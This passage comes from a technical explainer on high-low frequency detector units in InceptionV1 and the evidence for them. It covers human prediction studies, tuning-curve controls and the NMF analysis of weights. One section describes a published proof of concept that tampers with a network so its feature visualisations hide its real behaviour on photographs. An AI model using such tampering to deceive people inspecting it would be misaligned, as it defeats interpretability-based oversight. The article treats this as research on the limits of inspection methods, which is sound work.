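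The labels matched the responses well. Strong responses came from good curves, weaker ones from imperfect curves, and the most negative values before the ReLU from curves at the wrong angle. However, the unit was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and most of these responses were weak. Many of the images that excited it weakly had been labelled "no curve", but a closer look at what had excited the unit revealed faint curves in many of them.

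The researchers weighted each response by its strength to judge how much the weak responses matter. Suppose a unit gives a response of 1 at 90 positions and 30 at 10 positions. The strong responses make up 10 per cent of the positions but contribute 300 of the total response of 390, or 77 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the curve detector's activity. The rest included labelling errors and images that may have excited the unit for other reasons.

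Schubert and colleagues published no such count for high-low frequency detectors. Researchers could easily make one by sampling patches from all response levels, hiding the responses and asking people whether one side of each patch is finer than the other. The count would also show how often the unit responds to texture that is equally fine on both sides, which cannot be learned from the top examples.

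### Do the images help people predict responses?

If an image explains a unit, someone who sees it should be able to predict what else will excite the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. The example images were either generated with the 2017 method or taken from ImageNet.

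In the main experiment, ten people judged 45 units from mixed3a and later layers. They were right 82 per cent of the time with generated images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and others. When participants saw only one image that excited the unit, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent with a generated image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

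Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. They also acknowledge that the two test images came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses, which made the task as easy as possible.

Telling such extremes apart does not require people to know which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a different square of it in each of two copies. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions:

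| Example images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 per cent |
| Generated images | 67 per cent |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important part, or a mixture of photographs and generated images | 66 to 67 per cent |

Generated images helped participants a little, but no more than photographs did. Participants who saw no examples probably relied on common sense, since choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible was correct 63 per cent of the time. These results seriously weaken the claim that generated images are especially good at showing what causes a unit to respond.

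The result is weaker evidence about units as early as mixed3a. The covered squares measured 90 by 90 pixels, more than four times the area that a high-low frequency detector can respond to at one position. A square of this size hides both the fine and the coarse side, so the task cannot test whether people understand the relation between them. Both studies also ranked whole photographs by a unit's average response over its grid. Unlike a texture unit, which can respond all over an image, a high-low frequency detector responds only along certain borders. Its top photographs would therefore probably contain many borders, and participants would have to work out which part of each image mattered. Schubert and colleagues avoid this problem by showing crops.

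Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the simpler task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Photographs helped people more than generated images did for every network, and with photographs about 80 per cent of answers were correct. People did much worse when the test photographs produced less extreme responses. They can evidently learn what excites a unit most without learning how it responds to other images, so the missing count of weaker responses matters more.

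### Can the images be misleading?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's feature visualisations can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that makes a unit respond like a feather detector F to photographs and like a doughnut detector D to generated images. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. With a large constant k, the new unit A computes

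A = max(0, D − k × E) + max(0, F + k × E − k)

Suppose D is 3, F is 5 and k is 10. For a photograph, the first part is max(0, −7) = 0 and the second is 5, so A responds like the feather detector. For a generated image, the first part is 3 and the second is max(0, −5) = 0, so A responds like the doughnut detector. Since the search begins with noise, A responds like the doughnut detector throughout, and the final image shows a doughnut.

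The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they used another method to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical images, with no loss of accuracy. This happens only if someone tampers with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues consider it a proof of concept that may rarely be realistic. It matters most when the person supplying a network for inspection has something to hide.

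Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original InceptionV1. For each category in the last layer, they compared the activity caused by its generated image with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the network, these differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs from different categories. This suggests that the generated images excite late units by a different route through the network than photographs do. But the test covered only units in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good generated image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. A mixed3a unit has only a few layers before it, so there are fewer places where the route could differ. Researchers could check this by comparing how the units in conv2d2 respond to the generated image for mixed3a 136 and to that unit's top patches.

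In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses cannot guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint. If the highest response is 10 and the lowest is 0, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5, and no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. This is because another network could always have the same extremes but very different responses in between. They add that the argument extends to top photographs, since two units can share their top five or ten and differ everywhere else.

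This result describes the worst case, in which someone knows nothing else. It does not show that typical units behave so erratically, and researchers can rule out many of the alternatives by testing other images or reading the weights. Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualisation useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, and recommend always combining it with other methods. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also written in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. The study of high-low frequency detectors largely follows this advice, since researchers used the generated images to form a hypothesis that they could then test with other methods.

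More recent work gives some reassurance about familiar features. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain area known to respond to faces, different runs consistently produced face-like images. But the image with the highest predicted response was not always the clearest face, so the paper recommends inspecting several results and choosing a representative one by eye. This works if researchers know to look for a face. With a feature that no one expected, they could choose the images that best fit their first guess, so publishing every run would be safer.

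## What do responses to controlled test patterns show?

Schubert and colleagues also drew their own test patterns, with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They measured how the responses of the fifteen units in mixed3a changed with the pattern's angle and the difference between the two frequencies.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a plot of a unit's response against one controlled property of the stimulus. If x(θ) is a pattern drawn at angle θ and f is the unit's response, the curve is

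T(θ) = f(x(θ))

with everything else about the pattern held fixed. A single narrow peak means that the unit responds to only a small range of angles. A flat curve means that the angle makes no difference.

The method comes from visual neuroscience. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to bars and edges at one angle and much less to others. Many later experiments used gratings, which are regular stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Researchers often choose simple stimuli because they can vary them smoothly, according to *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022). Wang and Ponce treat every classic tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many more dimensions.

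The slice a researcher picks can matter a great deal. *Geometry and dimensionality reduction of feature spaces in primary visual cortex* (2015) models how the width of a cell's orientation curve depends on the frequency of the stripes, and compares the result with curves from cats. A tuning curve also doesn't show how a cell becomes selective. Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon needed three mechanisms (filtering, suppression and a nonlinear response) to explain why cells in two areas of the visual cortex differ in selectivity.

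### The two-sided patterns

Schubert and colleagues did not know how large the difference in frequency had to be, so they varied the ratio of the two frequencies as well as the angle. This also let them check whether a unit's preferred angle stayed the same at different ratios.

Their article gives no formula for the patterns, but it mentions that a related set, with one frequency per image, consisted of cosine waves at right angles to each other. The following formula is a reconstruction on that basis:

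u = x cos θ + y sin θ

v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

brightness = m + (c ÷ 2) × [cos(2πFu + φ) + cos(2πFv + φ)]

Here x and y give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the patch, u is its signed distance from the border, and v is its position along the border. F is the high frequency where u is negative and the low frequency elsewhere. The number m sets the average brightness, c the contrast and φ the phase of the waves.

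An example pattern has m = 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), c = 0.4, θ = 0 and φ = 0, with frequencies of 0.25 and 0.025 cycles per pixel. Its border is vertical, with the fine pattern on the left. At x = −2 and y = 2, both cosines are −1, so the brightness is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. At x = −4 and y = 4, both are 1 and the brightness is 0.9. On the right, moving from (2, 2) to (4, 4) changes the brightness only from 0.88 to 0.82.

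Each detector clearly preferred a limited range of angles, and the fifteen ranges together covered all 360 degrees. Schubert and colleagues do not state how wide the ranges are. If the preferred angles were evenly spaced, they would be 24 degrees apart.

This result rules out some simpler explanations. A unit that responds to fine texture anywhere in its receptive field, or one that responds to blur anywhere, would have a nearly flat curve. A line detector that responds to the border itself would have two equal peaks, half a turn apart. But a single peak could also come from a unit that responds to a step in brightness, if one half of the pattern is lighter, or from a unit that responds to fine texture on the left and ignores the right.

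### Rotational equivariance

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues relate such families to the standard mathematical definition of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in a given group,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of a detector family's responses at one position in image x. On the left of the equation, g rotates the image around that position, and on the right, it moves each response to the unit with the corresponding angle. The equation holds if rotating the image and then measuring the responses gives the same list as measuring the responses and then moving them.

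Olah and colleagues use ten curve detectors as their example. For fifteen evenly spaced high-low frequency detectors, the smallest rotation g would be 24 degrees. If an image produces the responses (9, 3, 0, …, 0, 3), rotating it by 24 degrees should produce (3, 9, 3, 0, …, 0), the same numbers shifted one place. Fifteen of these rotations return both the image and the list to their starting positions. Real families satisfy the equation only approximately, and some are missing rotated copies.

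Rotating a test pattern by 180 degrees replaces u with −u and v with −v in its formula. A line at u = 0 stays in place, so the responses of line detectors repeat every 180 degrees. The fine half moves from negative to positive u, so the responses of high-low frequency detectors repeat only after 360 degrees. The same is true of colour contrast detectors, because a half turn swaps the two hues. Responses from units that detect hatched textures repeat after only 90 degrees.

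Methods made for gratings therefore need some changes before they suit these units. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured orientation tuning in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. They used 36 angles between 0 and 180 degrees, which would miss half of the high-low family. Their selectivity index treats each response r(θ) as an arrow of that length, adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the total of all responses:

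index = |sum of r(θ) × e^(inθ)| ÷ sum of r(θ)

For gratings, n is 2, so the arrow for angle θ points in the direction 2θ. If a unit responds equally at 0 and 180 degrees because it detects borders of either polarity, its two arrows point the same way with n = 2, giving an index of 1, and cancel with n = 1, giving an index of 0. A unit that responds only at 0 degrees has an index of 1 in both cases, so n = 1 is the right choice for testing polarity because it separates the two kinds of unit. *Beyond topography* (2025) makes a similar distinction for units in convolutional networks, where one cycle of response per turn indicates a preference for a single direction and two cycles indicate ordinary orientation tuning.

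### What must be equal on both sides?

The result concerns frequency only if nothing else about the two halves explains the response. At least five properties need a control:

| Property | How it could mislead | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | one half is lighter in the region that affects the unit | exchange light and dark and measure again |
| Contrast | brightness varies more in one half | set the contrast of each half separately |
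| Colour | the halves differ in hue | use only greys, then repeat with several colours |
| Seam | the waves break off at the border and create an edge | fade one half into the other |
| Phase | the position of the crests changes the brightness near the border | compare several phases |

Schubert and colleagues report no control for any of these. Varying the frequency ratio helps a little, because a unit that still responds when both frequencies are equal must be responding to something other than a difference in frequency. But differences in brightness or contrast can persist over a wide range of ratios.

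Equal values of m and c on both sides do not ensure that the sides differ only in frequency. Suppose the unit mainly responds to the central 20 by 20 pixels of the example pattern. In that region, the fine half has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The coarse half shows only part of one broad wave, so its average is about 0.75 and its standard deviation about 0.09. The region therefore contains a step in brightness and contrast as well as a change in frequency.

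Repeating the test at a second phase would show whether a unit is only detecting brightness. Shifting both waves by half a cycle turns the light area on the right into a dark one with an average brightness of about 0.25. A unit that detects a lighter right side should then stop responding, whereas a high-low frequency detector should respond about as strongly as before.

However, researchers would have to report the phases separately. Mohan and colleagues show each grating at four phases and combine the responses by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A brightness detector that responds with 8, 0, 0 and 0 would therefore get the same result, 4, as a high-low frequency detector that responds with 4, 4, 4 and 4. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) use a separate measure of how strongly the response changes with phase, which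 would distinguish the two units.

The direction of the waves is another complication because, in the reconstruction, the waves turn with the border. A preference for fine stripes at one angle could therefore look like a preference for a border at that angle. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine waves in their single-frequency images do not look quite the same at every angle. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) avoids the problem by measuring frequency tuning with concentric rings, which have no overall orientation. For two-sided patterns, it would be easier to rotate the border without rotating the waves.

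### Frequency, contrast energy or blur?

Contrast energy is the average squared difference between each pixel's brightness and the mean. For stripes of amplitude a, it is a² ÷ 2, whatever their frequency. A unit could compare the contrast energy of an image's two halves without measuring frequency. Blurring one half can't show whether a unit responds to frequency or to contrast energy, because blur removes high frequencies and lowers the energy at the same time.

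The two can be separated by making the coarse stripes stronger than the fine ones. With amplitudes of 0.4 and 0.2, the coarse half has an energy of 0.08 and the fine half 0.02. The table compares three possible units that would all respond to a sharp texture on the left and a blurred one on the right. The blur-contrast unit needs fine detail on the left and none on the right, but does not need a coarse pattern. The table's predictions follow from the units' definitions, not from measurements.

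| Left half | Right half | Frequency contrast | Contrast energy | Blur contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine, 0.2 | coarse, 0.4 | strong | none | strong |
| coarse, 0.4 | fine, 0.2 | none | strong | none |
| coarse, 0.4 | coarse, 0.2 | none | strong | none |
| fine, 0.2 | plain grey | weaker | strong | strong |

The coarse stripes should repeat at least once within the region that affects the unit, or their contrast there will be lower than intended. The last row tests whether the units' name is accurate. If plain grey worked as well as coarse stripes, "fine detail beside no fine detail" would describe the units more accurately than "high beside low frequency".

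Another useful test pattern has coarse stripes on both sides and fine stripes added on the left. It is closer to a photograph of a sharp object in front of a blurred background, since sharp regions usually contain low frequencies too. If coarse detail on the fine side inhibits the unit, this pattern should excite it less than the two-sided one.

### The fuller tests on curve detectors

Members of the Circuits group tested curve detectors much more thoroughly. They rotated photographs that strongly excited one curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and as one unit stopped responding, another started.

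The researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and curvature. Some drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would excite the unit, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The strongest response rose with each step towards a smooth curve.

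These tests also showed some flaws in the curve detectors. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift their response by several standard deviations. Some curve detectors in earlier layers also responded weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Those in mixed3b did not, but as a family they did not cover some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill such gaps. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the Circuits researchers built curve detectors by hand, which responded to artificial curves much as the natural ones did across a range of radii and angles.

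For high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues report only the test that varies angle and frequency ratio. Olah and colleagues recommend the test with rotated examples for checking any such family, and it would be easy to run on the hummingbird patch. It would use real textures and change only their angle. However, any difference in brightness would rotate with the feathers, so a family of brightness detectors would pass too. The test can show that the units detect the same feature at different angles, but it can't identify the feature.

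Rotating a digital photograph by anything other than a quarter turn usually blurs fine detail slightly, because it averages neighbouring pixels. This hardly matters for curves, but the blur alone might make a high-low frequency detector respond less. Comparing only quarter turns would avoid the blur but leave just four angles per photograph.

### Blurred shapes in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair measured responses to blur in AlexNet in 2019, but with patterns that suit these units poorly. They used 51 simple bright shapes, such as circles, on a dark background and rotated them to get 362 images. They showed the network each image at seven levels of blur, from sharp to a blur with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, for a total of 2,534 images.

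They recorded the blur level that produced each unit's strongest response. In the second convolutional layer, 62 per cent of the 256 units responded most strongly to no blur, 10 per cent to maximum blur and 28 per cent to an intermediate level. They then applied two criteria for blur selectivity, both of which required the strongest response to come at an intermediate level. Twenty-eight units met the lax criterion, which also required the average response at that level to exceed the averages at no blur and at maximum blur. Only seven met the strict criterion, which required the average to exceed every individual response at those two extremes.

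Most of those seven preferred blur throughout their receptive field. Only one was a blur-contrast boundary unit, and Entezari and Bair name four more among the 28. As they had expected, this is far fewer than the 36 they found by looking at preferred patches. If a unit prefers blur on one side and sharp detail on the other, blurring the whole image makes one side match its preference better and the other side worse. For example, if a unit subtracts the amount of fine detail on the right from the amount on the left, a sharp shape with a detail level of 5 on each side gives 0, and so does a blurred shape with a level of 1 on each side.

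The natural patches provide better evidence of polarity. For the boundary unit that met the strict criterion, texture and blur switched sides between the patches that activated it most and those that suppressed it most. But the gradient from light to dark also reversed, so the unit could be responding to brightness instead.

Entezari and Bair also compared each unit's strongest response to the shapes with its strongest response to 50,000 photographs. In the second layer, the response to shapes averaged just over a third of the response to photographs for units mostly insensitive to colour, and a smaller fraction for colour-sensitive units. A weak response to grey test patterns is therefore poor evidence against a proposed feature. They recommended developing stimuli with boundaries defined by blur. The two-sided patterns of 2021 are close to this, but they use two separate frequencies instead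 of a sharp and a blurred version of the same texture.

### Later measurements of frequency tuning

Researchers have since measured the frequency preferences of many network units, mostly by showing them one frequency at a time. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) used small patches of stripes with ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases. It found that networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image have frequency preferences closer to those of cells in the monkey visual cortex.

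Training images also affect which frequencies units prefer. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) showed gratings to networks trained on only sharp pictures and to networks trained on both sharp and blurred ones. Units in the sharp-only networks preferred much higher frequencies, while units in networks trained with strong blur preferred the lowest. In most networks, blur training also made units respond to a wider range of frequencies. If high-low frequency detectors form in blur-trained networks at all, their high-frequency side might therefore prefer lower frequencies than it does in InceptionV1.

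*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested networks with stripes and noise at frequencies from 0.5 to 32 cycles per degree of the visual field. Many of the networks were less sensitive at low frequencies, possibly because they had learned to ignore gradual changes in lighting. The tests measured the response of each network as a whole, so they do not show which units are responsible.

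Lima and colleagues measured how individual units responded to gratings in networks trained to predict the activity of mouse brain cells. The units' preferred frequency averaged 0.126 cycles per pixel, or one cycle about every 8 pixels. Each grating filled the whole image, so a unit that compares two frequencies might have responded weakly to all of them and seemed to have no clear preference.

No one seems to have repeated the two-sided experiment with controls for brightness, contrast and phase. A repeat could use a statistical check from Mohan and colleagues. They shuffle the orientation labels on the curve for each frequency, recalculate the selectivity index and keep the highest value. A unit counts as selective only if its real index exceeds nearly all of these shuffled values, which corrects for choosing the frequency that gives the unit its highest index. The same procedure would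 work for frequency ratios if the experimenter samples the full circle and uses the index with n = 1.

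## How does the network compute a difference in frequency?

A unit only adds up weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, so a single unit connected directly to the pixels cannot compare how fine the detail is on the two sides of a patch. Units in several successive layers can make this comparison together, and the weights between conv2d2 and mixed3a show how in InceptionV1.

### Why a single filter fails

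A linear filter is a weighted sum of pixels, which is what a first-layer unit computes before its ReLU. If s(x) is the brightness of a pattern at pixel x and w(x) is the filter's weight there, the response is

L = sum over all x of w(x) × s(x)

Suppose s(x) gives brightness relative to the pattern's average, so that light areas are positive, dark areas are negative and the mean is zero. As the pattern slides through one full cycle, each pixel takes every value in the pattern equally often. Its average value is therefore zero, and

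average of L over all phases = sum over all x of w(x) × 0 = 0

This is true for any weights and any frequency. For example, a filter with weights of +1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels outputs 2 for one-pixel stripes that alternate between +1 and −1, but −2 after the stripes move by one pixel.

Adding a ReLU helps only partly. It turns the −2 into 0, so the average response to the stripes becomes 1, but the unit still responds in only one of the two positions. A single filter also cannot make fine detail inhibitory in every position. If fine stripes lower its sum in one position, they raise it by the same amount when shifted by half a cycle. Fine detail must excite a high-low frequency detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, wherever the lines of the texture fall.

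A row of 16 pixels illustrates a way round the problem. The numbers are made up and do not come from the network.

Left half: +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

Right half: +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1

Each half adds up to 0, so subtracting the right sum from the left gives 0. Starting the calculation with the seven pairs of neighbouring pixels in each half gives a different result. Half the absolute difference within a pair measures fine detail, and half the absolute sum measures coarse content.

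| Total for each half | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Fine detail, \|difference\| ÷ 2 over all pairs | 7 | 1 |
| Coarse content, \|sum\| ÷ 2 over all pairs | 0 | 6 |

A detector for fine detail on the left can now combine the two measures with opposite signs:

response = (7 − 1) + (6 − 0) = 12

The mirror image gives −12, which a ReLU turns into 0, and fine stripes in both halves also give 0. Moving the fine stripes by one pixel does not change the response, and moving the coarse pattern by two pixels lowers it only to 10.

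A plain luminance edge, with −1 throughout the left half and +1 throughout the right, has no fine detail and a coarse content of 7 on each side. The response is therefore 0, but only because the two sides are equally far from mid-grey. An edge from mid-grey (0) to white (+1) would give a response of 7, because this measure of coarse content also counts plain brightness. A broad filter whose weights add up to zero would avoid this error. Real low-frequency units could have the same flaw, and testing them on plain light surfaces would help show whether they do.

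The essential step is to take absolute values before adding. Two ReLU units with opposite weights can do this, because

|d| = max(0, d) + max(0, −d)

InceptionV1 has the necessary parts. Members of the Circuits group found that first-layer units for edges at a given angle almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. Some units in conv2d1 add the two members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Max pooling then makes the edge's exact position matter less.

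The calculation needs at least two layers of weights with a ReLU between them. AlexNet's detectors are in its second convolutional layer, the earliest layer that could contain them.

### An older design from vision science

Vision scientists had already used the same steps to explain how people see borders between textures. In the classical model that Graham (2011) describes, a simple cell in the visual cortex adds the stimulation of some parts of its receptive field and subtracts that of others. A cell's firing rate cannot be negative, so the model sets negative results to zero. Neuroscientists call this half-wave rectification, and it is the same operation as a ReLU.

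In *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, Malik and Perona (1990) built a model of texture perception on such cells. The model first applies many small filters to the image and rectifies their responses. Strong responses then suppress weak ones nearby. Finally, the model finds texture boundaries with wide, odd-symmetric filters, whose weights on one side are the negatives of those on the other. Liu and Wang (2002) note that many models of texture discrimination share this general structure, known as filter–rectify–filter, and that the rectification is necessary.

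Entezari and Bair also suggest that their blur-contrast units in AlexNet may be related to the large literature on second-order boundaries, which separate regions that differ in texture but not in brightness. The detectors are therefore closer to earlier ideas than the surprise at their discovery might suggest. However, the older models gave no reason to expect that a trained network would contain a family of units comparing high with low frequency in particular.

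The simplest second-order unit needs only one measure, such as the amount of fine detail. It could subtract the amount on the right from the amount on the left, which gives 7 − 1 = 6 in the example above. It would respond equally strongly whether the right side contained broad stripes or nothing at all. A high-low frequency detector also measures coarse content, so broad stripes on the right should make it respond more strongly.

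### Two groups of earlier units

Schubert and colleagues looked for these measures in the weights from conv2d2 to the detectors in mixed3a. Each conv2d2 unit has nine weights to each detector, one for each position in a 3×3 window. For mixed3a 110, most of the weights fall into two groups. In one, units excite the detector from the left side of the window and inhibit it from the right. In the other, they do the opposite.

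The other detectors have similar weights, arranged at different angles. The researchers were surprised to find the same two groups of conv2d2 units in every detector. One group, which includes conv2d2 123, seems to respond to textures with generally high frequencies, and the other to textures with generally low frequencies.

The weights are important evidence against the idea that these units detect texture on only one side, which feature visualisation and photographs could not rule out. A one-sided texture detector would have weights close to zero on the side it ignores. The actual weights on that side are negative for fine detail and positive for coarse detail, so fine texture there should lower the response.

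Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights in each column follow a 1-2-1 pattern, much like a Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in pictures. A Sobel filter for vertical edges has these weights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A Sobel filter normally applies its weights to brightness, while the detectors apply similar weights to measures of frequency. Suppose the amount of fine detail is 4 in the left column, 2 in the middle and 0 on the right, and coarse detail is 1, 2 and 3 in the same columns. With the weights in the table, fine detail contributes 4 × 4 − 4 × 0 = 16. Coarse detail has the opposite weights, so it contributes 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8, for a total of 24. Rotating the weights by 90 degrees makes both contributions 0, because the top and bottom rows of the input are identical.

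The two sides partly overlap in the image. The left and right columns of the window are 16 pixels apart, but each position in the window can depend on a patch 27 pixels wide, so the patches overlap by up to 11 pixels. Detail near the border can count for both sides, which may be one reason the detectors do not need a perfectly placed border.

### Where does the direction come from?

The weights also show where in the network the detectors acquire their preferred angles. Schubert and colleagues considered two hypotheses. According to the "equivariant→equivariant" hypothesis, conv2d2 already contains units that respond to a change from high to low frequency in a particular direction. In the extreme case, a mixed3a detector would pass on the response of one such unit. In a more moderate version, it would combine several of them into a larger, more reliable detector. According to the "invariant→equivariant"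 hypothesis, the inputs have no preferred direction, and the detector's direction comes entirely from where its weights are positive and negative.

The hypotheses predict different weights:

| | Direction inherited from conv2d2 | Direction created in mixed3a |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to different detectors | different units for different angles | the same units for all angles |
| Weights from one important input | positive along the border | positive on one side, negative on the other |
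| From one detector to the next | the choice of inputs and the weight pattern both change | only the weight pattern rotates |

The main weights match the right-hand column on all three points, so the direction seems to arise at least mostly in mixed3a.

Curve detectors, by comparison, mostly get their direction from earlier curve detectors. Olah and colleagues show that earlier curve detectors excite later ones at the same angle and inhibit those at the opposite angle. To detect a curve at another angle, the network needs both a rotated weight pattern and different inputs.

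A single rule describes both cases. If T rotates the whole arrangement, including positions in the window, and W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

For curve detectors, T replaces the input unit a with its rotated counterpart. An input unit that detects fine texture at any angle has no rotated counterpart, so T(a) is the same unit and only its position in the window changes. This rule holds only approximately in trained networks.

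Other units share the design of high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to black and white on one side and colour on the other. The network builds these from a general colour signal and a general black-and-white signal, again by rotating one weight pattern.

### Reducing the weights to two factors

Judging groups of weights by eye can mislead, so Schubert and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the weights of six detectors. This mathematical method approximates a large table of weights by combining a few groups of inputs.

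Let W be a table with one row for every combination of a detector and a window position and one column for each conv2d2 unit. Six detectors with nine positions each make 54 rows, and conv2d2 has 192 units, so W has 10,368 entries. With two factors, the weight from unit i to detector d at position p is approximately

W(d, p, i) ≈ S(d, p, 1) × C(1, i) + S(d, p, 2) × C(2, i)

where every C is zero or positive and S can have either sign. C is called the channel factor and gives the contribution of each conv2d2 unit to a group. S is the spatial factor and gives the strength and sign of the group's influence at each position. Together they contain 108 + 384 = 492 numbers, less than a twentieth as many as W.

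Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers in either factor. The version used here is one-sided, since S has to be able to represent inhibition as well as excitation. A small invented example shows how it works. A detector has two positions and three inputs, of which A and B respond to fine detail and C to coarse detail:

| Weight from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left position | +4 | +2 | −3 |
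| Right position | −4 | −2 | +3 |

One-sided NMF can reproduce this table exactly with two factors. The first contains A with a coefficient of 2 and B with a coefficient of 1. Its spatial weights are +2 on the left and −2 on the right. The second contains only C, with a coefficient of 1 and spatial weights of −3 on the left and +3 on the right.

If coefficients could be negative, a single factor would be enough. It would contain A, B and C with coefficients of 4, 2 and −3, and its spatial weights would be +1 and −1. The two factors are separate partly because the method forbids negative coefficients, so finding two is by itself weak evidence that the network treats high and low frequency as separate signals. Stronger evidence is that the units in each factor share a frequency preference.

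Schubert and colleagues call the results the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. They repeated the analysis for conv2d1, one layer further back. The five largest coefficients are:

| Factor | Earlier layer | Five largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| HF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| LF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| HF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
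| LF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Coefficients can be compared within a factor but not between factors, because doubling all of a factor's coefficients and halving its spatial weights leaves the product unchanged. The HF-factor's larger coefficients therefore do not show that it has more influence. In conv2d2, the fifth-largest coefficient is 59 per cent of the largest for the HF-factor and 77 per cent for the LF-factor, so the low-frequency signal is spread more evenly over its main units. The fifth coefficient in every list is still well above zero, so each factor probably includes many more units.

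### Do the factors really respond to frequency?

A factor is a weighted sum of units, so researchers can use feature visualisation to generate images that excite it, as they would for a single unit. This produced general fine texture for the HF-factor and general coarse texture for the LF-factor. These images did not rule out a preference for particular fine or coarse patterns, so Schubert and colleagues also tested the factors with artificial images.

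Each image contained only one frequency, because the factors do not detect a border. The researchers varied the frequency and rotated the pattern. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. Rotation had little effect on the responses. This supports the view that the detectors' directional preference arises in mixed3a, since that would require inputs with little or no such preference.

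The patterns had between one and ten cycles across the full image, but the researchers do not state the image size. If the images were 224 pixels wide, InceptionV1's usual size, the finest pattern repeated about every 22 pixels, which is more than the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 unit can respond to. The test would then have left out much finer patterns, such as stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. If the images were smaller, the finest pattern was finer too.

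At the other end of the range, a pattern with one cycle across the image is almost plain within the unit's small receptive field. A strong response there would mean that the LF-factor detects smooth surfaces at least as much as broad stripes. Measuring its response to plain grey surfaces at several brightness levels would test this, and would also show whether it has the same flaw as the crude measure in the 16-pixel example.

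Schubert and colleagues do not explain how the low-frequency units arise, but Entezari and Bair report relevant evidence from AlexNet. Unit 118 in its second layer prefers blur across its whole receptive field, and regular fine textures suppress it most. Its response was negative for all 362 sharp shapes and highest for shapes blurred with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Many other units in the layer also preferred medium blur, so Entezari and Bair conclude that inhibition from high-frequency units in the first layer is common. A low-frequency unit may therefore respond to blur partly because fine detail inhibits it.

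### Putting the factors together

The spatial factors for HF and LF are very close to mirror images in sign. Wherever the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it by a similar relative amount, and the reverse. If H(p) and L(p) are the strengths of the two factors at position p, on a suitable scale, the detector's response is approximately

output = max(0, sum over all p of S(p) × [H(p) − L(p)] + b)

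The difference H(p) − L(p) measures how fine the detail is at each position. A high-low frequency detector is therefore much like an edge detector that works on a map of fineness instead of brightness.

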